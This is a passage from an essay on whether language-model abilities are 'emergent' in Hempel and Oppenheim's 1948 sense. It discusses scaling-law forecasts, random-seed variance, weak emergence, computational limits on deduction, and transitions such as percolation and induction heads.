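"Predictably" here means that accuracy lies close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The 39% figure for those tasks is therefore relative to one kind of law. A task whose accuracy rises suddenly may well follow a sigmoid, though Lourie and colleagues point out that sigmoids are hard to extrapolate. They also found that the behaviour of a task can depend on details of the set-up, so a scaling law from one experiment may not hold in another. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test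 of everyday knowledge, rises and falls in one study and follows a clean law in another. The two studies used different models and different numbers of answer options, among other things.

Researchers can also fail to find a law because they ran too few experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for a law for the loss in models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They varied the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that people choose before training. They could not estimate any law reliably from 16 combinations of settings per model size, but they got an accurate one from 256. Someone who had stopped at 16 might have concluded that small models don't follow scaling laws. Even the accurate law had limits, because small errors compound as it is extrapolated further.

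Chance differences between training runs are another obstacle. Two runs with the same recipe, data and compute can end with different scores because they start from different random seeds, which set things like the initial weights. Most Delphi budgets originally had a single run, and with only those runs, the logit-mixing forecasts had an average error of 10.2 points. Averaging over several seeds at most budgets cut the error to 3.3 points. Lourie and colleagues (2025) also cite work by Zhao and colleagues for the point that some jumps stay "stubbornly emergent" when researchers change the metric. If runs that share a recipe differ in whether they acquire an ability, compute alone cannot predict whether a particular run will acquire it. Adding the seed to G would help only with a law that connects seeds to abilities, which nobody has.

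Other researchers look for better evidence in the models themselves. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) fed an expert's solution through a model and recorded, for example, how highly the model ranked each of the expert's tokens. They extrapolated accuracy from early stages of training across an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of existing methods. Snell and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned models, training them further on varying amounts of data from the task, and fit a law to the effect of the amount of data. Like hints, both methods change what the forecaster may know.

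### Deduction when a theory gives only probabilities

Hempel and Oppenheim defined emergence by what one can deduce and set statistical laws aside, but forecasts of abilities are often statistical. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict a language model's later accuracy from the first 20% of its training run. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard law, even though they gave the standard law the true future loss. The network also gives a range for each forecast, and ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

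Suppose such a theory gives a model an 80% chance of scoring between 20% and 30%. It doesn't follow that the model will score 25.9%, or even that its score will fall in that range. On a strict reading of the 1948 definition, the score is emergent relative to this theory, however good the theory is. Anything that involves chance would also count as emergent, and the label would no longer distinguish mysterious abilities from well-understood ones.

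A better reading keeps the deduction but changes W to a statement about probability. The theory then strictly implies that "a model trained in this way has an 80% chance of scoring between 20% and 30%". No single run can confirm or refute that statement, so the test has to cover many forecasts, as it did for Hu and colleagues. The ranges must also be narrow enough to be useful, since a range from 0% to 100% is never wrong. The drawback is that the new W describes models trained in a certain way and leaves open whether this particular model has the ability.

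Some of the chance variation comes from measurement. If a model with a true accuracy of 26% answers 256 questions once each, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of up to 2.7 points, nearly as large as the hinted forecast's error. Van Adrichem and colleagues reduced this noise by sampling 64 unaided answers per question from each model, but more sampling doesn't remove differences between seeds.

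One can also question whether the 19.5 million fitted parameters in Hu and colleagues' network make a theory. The network's forecasts follow from its inputs by calculation, which is all the definition of emergence requires, but it contains no law that a person could state. Hempel and Oppenheim held that whatever allows a prediction also supplies an explanation, which is hard to believe in the case of this network.

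### How to word a verdict

To be usable, a verdict should include the property, the tolerance, the theory and the data. For the worked case, it could be: "An accuracy of 25.9% on GSM8K at 10²³ FLOPs is emergent, to within 3 points, relative to a sigmoid fitted to the unaided scores of Delphi models up to 10²² FLOPs. It is not emergent relative to the joint law fitted to hinted scores up to 10²⁰ FLOPs." The first sentence holds even though the sigmoid gives a forecast, because that forecast is 12 points too low and so does not imply 25.9% to within 3 points.

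Neither sentence will go out of date once its blanks are filled in. People often want to claim more broadly that no known theory predicts an ability, and that claim needs a date, such as "emergent relative to this theory and these data, as of this date". In late November 2026, for example, *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) presented laws meant to describe evaluation metrics as well as losses, at any scale and any point in training. Anyone who made the broader claim in October would now have to check it against these laws.

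Predictions also depend on when the data were collected. Zhang and colleagues estimated the accuracy that the best models reach at a given amount of pretraining compute, then checked the estimates against later models. The estimates held up well on four of six benchmarks, but newer models kept exceeding them in mathematics.

For dangerous capabilities, the relevant theory and data are those developers have before they train the model, because a law found afterwards comes too late to warn them. An ability that is emergent relative to a developer's own forecasting method could arrive without warning. An error like the standard law's 13 points is in the worse direction, because the model turns out more capable than expected. Hints could help with this forecasting. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt at a long task and letting the model finish it, but they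 have not tried this on safety tests. The method also requires a successful attempt, which may not exist for a task that no person or model has yet done.

A forecast for a pretrained model may also underestimate the models people later build from it. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models do much worse in mathematics than the best models built on similar compute with further training. If a dangerous ability followed the same pattern, a safety threshold in FLOPs based on last year's models would be too high for this year's.

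## Judging whether emergence is only a gap in theory

Under Hempel and Oppenheim's definition, an ability stops being emergent once a good enough theory predicts it. The hinted scaling law predicted the largest Delphi model's accuracy on GSM8K to within 3 points, so that accuracy is not emergent, at least to that precision. But that model solves a quarter of the problems while the small models solve almost none, and this would be true even if nobody had predicted it. Critics can therefore object that the definition describes the forecaster's knowledge instead of the model.

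### Deriving an ability from the weights

The definition also seems to let anyone who has a copy of a language model remove all its emergence. Let the parts be the network's units, often called neurons, and let G contain every weight and connection. T then needs only the rule that each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by the weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. From these premises and a question, a computer can work out the probability of every possible next token, and so how often the model will answer correctly. Havlík (2025) grants in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic. Its replies vary mainly because developers have it choose tokens at random according to their probabilities.

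The ban on trivial attribute classes doesn't block this derivation, because a list of weights entails nothing about arithmetic without the rule for the units, which belongs to T.

Yet the derivation does not explain how the model works. A model with 175 billion parameters performs about 350 billion operations per token, roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Someone who checked them all would know that the model adds numbers correctly, but not how it does so. Havlík quotes researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, who said in 2023 that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it leads to the behaviour they see.

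Hempel and Oppenheim warn against judging an explanation by whether it feels familiar, because that varies from person to person. They also suggest that one source of the doctrine of emergence is the common feeling that we don't really understand a phenomenon until we have a theory of its micro-structure. Researchers have had the complete micro-theory of language models from the start, but they still feel that they don't understand the models.

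The philosopher Mark Bedau's notion of weak emergence fits this situation better. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau 1997) describes "an innocent form of emergence", in which one can derive a property of a system from facts about its parts, but only by simulating the system's states one after another. *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* (Lohse 2025) illustrates this with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of agents live on a grid, and each wants no more than, say, 70% of its neighbours to be of the other kind. Even this mild preference turns a random arrangement into separate neighbourhoods, but nobody can derive the pattern from the rules without running the model.

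Bedau doubts that such a simulation counts as prediction. Lohse replies that it does, because a computer can run it faster than a real neighbourhood changes. This reply is weaker for language models. An exact simulation of a trained network is another copy of the network, and an exact simulation of its training takes as much computation as the training itself, so forecasting an ability this way requires building the model first. A developer can still use the method before release, by testing the model to predict what the released copies will do.

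Some philosophers, such as Wilson in 2013, have objected that weak emergence is only about what people can know. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* defends a metaphysical reading, which is what Bedau intended, and Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, counts weak emergence among the objectivist approaches. The metaphysical reading has some merit, because whether a short cut exists doesn't depend on whether anyone has found it. For language models, whether emergence is only a gap in theory may also depend on the property. The hinted law is a short cut to a model's approximate score on GSM8K, although it starts from smaller models' scores and not from the weights. It doesn't help predict which problems the model will get right.

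### Limiting the permitted computation

The 1948 definition sets no limit on the length of a deduction. One could repair it by adding a computing budget, B, so that W is emergent if

T, D ⊬ W(w) in at most B steps

If B is smaller than the number of operations needed to run the model, the derivation from the weights no longer counts. The ability is then emergent until someone finds a shorter derivation.

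*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also makes emergence depend on how much computing power an observer has. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which a simple rule repeatedly updates a grid of cells. An observer with plenty of computing power can predict a distant state by applying the rule repeatedly. An observer with less has to learn a catalogue of recurring patterns, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid, and how they collide. Under the paper's definition, a system is emergent if both observers need to learn roughly the same amount to predict one step, but the difference in how much they need to learn to predict many steps grows without limit as the system gets larger.

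Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, but they found similar behaviour in a simpler system of the same kind. They trained some networks to predict a distant state directly and others to work through the states in between. With little training compute, the direct networks did better, gradually learning more of the patterns. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks suddenly became better, probably because they had learnt the simple rule.

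Limiting computation alone isn't enough, because T could be a huge table listing every answer, which would make every deduction short. The repaired definition therefore also needs a limit on the size of T. Even then, a forecasting network like the one Hu and colleagues trained could make an ability no longer count as emergent without stating any law. Limiting computation explains why deriving an ability from the weights is useless for forecasting it, but not what would count as understanding it.

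### Theories that lack the words

The definition can also be too easy to satisfy, because a theory about weights and sums contains no term for addition or deception. The remedy is to add the known linking laws to T, as Hempel and Oppenheim do for biology.

For addition, the link is a scoring rule, which counts an answer as right if its digits match the correct sum. For deception, nobody has a reliable rule for identifying it from a list of weights, and people may dispute whether even the outputs are deceptive. The derivation from the weights therefore removes the emergence of addition but not, so far, of deception. Hempel and Oppenheim quote a similar claim by the psychologist Edward Tolman. He held that behaviour corresponds completely to molecular facts about the body, but that nobody can infer the properties of behaviour from those facts before working out many empirical correlations.

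If any linking statement could be added to T, emergence would be too easy to remove. One could add "the largest GPT-3 model can add three-digit numbers", and that ability would no longer be emergent. Hempel and Oppenheim's account of laws rules this out. Their example is the statement that every apple in a certain basket at a certain time is red. The statement is general in form, but it doesn't explain why one of the apples is red, because it covers only a limited set of objects and names a particular basket. A list of known models and their scores fails to explain a model's ability for the same reasons.

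Du and colleagues' finding that some abilities appear at a loss of about 2.2 is harder to classify as a law. It may apply to any number of future models, but only those trained on the same text. Hempel and Oppenheim accept some laws about particular objects, such as a law of falling bodies on the moon, if they follow from more general laws, but nobody has yet derived the 2.2 figure from such laws.

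### When the model itself changes abruptly

Another objection is that some jumps are real events in the model, so they can't be just gaps in a theory. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, studied such jumps in a setting where they knew exactly what there was to learn. They invented a language with a simple grammar and rules about which words go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. It had 900 entities, such as "man", and 18,000 properties, divided among 10 classes. Each entity had a random 15% of its class's properties. They trained a GPT-style network on fresh sentences at every step and gave it three tasks: writing sentences freely, unscrambling them, and writing sentences that contain given words.

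The network learnt the grammar within about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps, it went from almost never combining subjects, verbs and objects properly to always doing so, and its loss suddenly dropped. Soon after, it became much better at the other two tasks. The improvement showed in exact match, the share of correct tokens and the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain it.

Learning which descriptions suit which entities took longer. Accuracy stayed slightly above 10%, about what guessing among 10 classes would give, before climbing to 30–35%. Memorising the training pairs would have given at most 20%, so the network must have inferred some pairs that were not in its training data.

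Lubana and colleagues explain the start of this climb with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links join up into a large cluster. Draw a dot for each entity and each property, and a line for each pair in the training data. If the data link "man" to "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" to "walk", there is a path from "lawyer" to "stoic", and the network can infer that lawyers may be stoic. While there are few lines, the dots form many small islands. A large cluster begins to form when the fraction of possible lines passes a threshold of about

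p_c ≈ 1/√(|E| · |K|)

where |E| is the number of entities and |K| the number of properties. For 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the size of one class, this is only about 400 of the 162,000 possible lines. Four times as many properties would require twice as many lines. When the researchers added properties, the transition did come later, and their model predicted the shift.

The network really changed, and a theory predicts how the timing of the change depends on the data. Relative to that theory, the shift in timing is not emergent in Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 sense. But Lubana and colleagues had designed the language and knew which structures to look for, and nobody has a comparable list of structures for ordinary text.

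They also question whether the mirage paper's continuous metric measures progress at addition. If the right answer is 21, 22 and 11 have the same edit distance because each has one wrong digit, although 22 is numerically much closer.

### Transitions in ordinary language models

The best-studied transition in models trained on ordinary text involves induction heads, which Barez and colleagues describe in detail. Induction heads are parts of a network that continue repeated sequences. For example, after A B C A B, they look back to the first A B and predict C. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and the models became much better at using earlier text during the same period. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, the improvement came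 earlier, which is good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement.

Some researchers have looked for jumps using continuous measures. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports abrupt switches in behaviour during training that persist when the score is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to matching grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For most grammatical rules, the gap widens during the same part of training in which accuracy rises, while the overall loss falls smoothly.

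Evidence from inside the models is more mixed. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tracks how much models share internal representations between languages. In BLOOM-1b1, an open multilingual model, one measure of sharing jumped from 0.13 to 0.79, while in the smaller BLOOM-560M it never passed 0.26 during pretraining. But the jump happened somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and the paper compared only 30 saved versions across five model sizes, so a fairly gradual rise could look much the same.

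Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, found a transition in a tiny model's vocabulary that its loss curve didn't show. Part of their evidence is a count of correctly spelled words, which is itself a kind of exact match.

Even a continuous measure can exaggerate a change. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a case in which such a measure jumped by 0.69 while the gap between the underlying logits changed by only 0.009. The function that turns logits into probabilities amplified the change 77 times.

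Other internal changes are gradual. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that language models develop their representations of numbers smoothly during pretraining. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports both sudden and gradual changes in a single training run. The model's ability to distinguish sentences that differed in one emotional or moral word became detectable suddenly, within 1,000 steps, while its grasp of syntax developed gradually. Whether a change looks gradual can also depend on which parts researchers examine. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many components improved slowly but their combined effect was a sharp transition.

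Some sharp transitions are real changes in models, but a sharp change needn't be unpredictable. Water freezes abruptly, yet we can predict when with a thermometer and a table of freezing points. Gradual changes can also be unpredictable. English has changed slowly since 1600, but nobody then could have predicted today's slang. Whether freezing is emergent in Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 sense depends on which theory and facts we may use to predict it. Freezing is easy to predict from a table but much harder to deduce from facts about single water molecules.

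### Other meanings of the word

Some scientists would define emergence without mentioning prediction. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, calls a property emergent if the whole has it and the individual parts don't. A piece of gold, for example, is shiny even though its individual atoms aren't. McKenzie treats abruptness and unpredictability as separate characteristics, and says that nobody has established whether either is necessary or sufficient for this kind of novelty.

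McKenzie's definition doesn't contradict Hempel and Oppenheim's, because McKenzie uses "emergent" to mean something else. Gold's shine is still emergent in McKenzie's sense even if physicists can fully deduce it from the atoms. The definition still needs a part relation, since a large enough grain of gold is shiny too. But it can't settle the dispute between Wei and Schaeffer. No single unit of a network can add numbers or write a sentence, so on this definition the abilities of small models are as emergent as those of large ones.

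In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell connect emergence with compact higher-level descriptions, such as fluid dynamics, which predicts the flow of water from a few bulk quantities without tracking any molecules. The change to the new description needn't be abrupt. They would call a language model's success at a task emergent only if the network had also formed new, compressed representations. A high score isn't enough, since a pocket calculator is also very capable. They ask for evidence about the internal mechanism because training adjusts every part of a network individually, whereas the order in a crystal arises from many similar parts that follow simple rules.

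Researchers seem to have come close to a compact explanation of small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Barez and colleagues report that researchers found these networks add using trigonometric identities, so a short algorithm can replace a long list of weights in explaining how they work. The networks developed this algorithm gradually, before their accuracy on new problems suddenly rose.

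This usage almost reverses the 1948 one, because finding a successful theory of the whole can count as evidence for emergence. In Hempel and Oppenheim's own example of a gas, the gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without reference to molecules, so these are good candidates for emergent properties in the sense used by the Krakauers and Mitchell. But physicists can derive the law from a theory of molecular motion and principles linking that motion to temperature. Relative to that theory, the gas's behaviour isn't emergent in the 1948 sense, though it can still be emergent in the other sense.

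Havlík disagrees with Hempel and Oppenheim more directly, arguing that debates about metrics and loss thresholds miss the ontological nature of emergence in neural networks. On this view, abilities belong to the whole system and arise from nonlinear interactions among its units. A network's ability to recognise cats, for example, isn't located in any one unit or layer. Havlík also stresses how sensitive networks are to small changes. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have as much effect as re-randomising all of them.

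These facts about networks don't make emergence absolute. Even if no single unit can recognise a cat, one can still deduce the network's ability to do so from all the weights and connections together. Sensitivity to one weight doesn't make abilities unpredictable either. Barez and colleagues report that training runs with different seeds generally acquire abilities at similar stages, though some runs differ substantially. Similarly, people can predict that July will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any particular day.

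To refute Hempel and Oppenheim, Havlík would need to show what Lohse calls strong emergence, where a property can't be deduced from the parts even in principle because of how the world is. A network's answers can be derived from its weights, so they aren't strongly emergent. This doesn't settle whether other properties that someone might ascribe to a network, such as consciousness, are strongly emergent.

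### Facts about the model

Even if emergence is always relative to a theory, Hempel and Oppenheim go too far if they mean that it reflects only what people know. How hard a lock is to pick depends on the burglar's tools, but the same tools open some locks and not others because the locks differ. Likewise, the same formula, fitted to the same kind of data, predicts some abilities and fails to predict others. The reasons include facts about the models, such as whether their errors on different tokens are independent and how much their abilities vary between random seeds.

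Hempel and Oppenheim's own view of laws supports this. In the 1770s, Johann Bode proposed a formula for the planets' distances from the sun. The evidence favoured it until astronomers discovered Neptune, which didn't fit. Hempel and Oppenheim say the formula was never a law, even while the evidence favoured it, because a law must be true.

Hempel and Oppenheim's definition of emergence does not require T to be true. The statement "every language model scores 25.9% on GSM8K" implies the largest Delphi model's score and so removes that score's emergence, though it is plainly false. If T had to be true, people would still choose which theories to consider, but only theories consistent with the models' actual behaviour could remove emergence.

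One could also ask whether an ability is emergent relative to every true theory below a given size and computing budget. If those limits and the permitted facts are fixed, the answer wouldn't depend on what anyone knows. This is probably the closest the 1948 definition can come to Bedau's view that emergence is objective. Nobody has shown that any ability of a language model is emergent in this sense.
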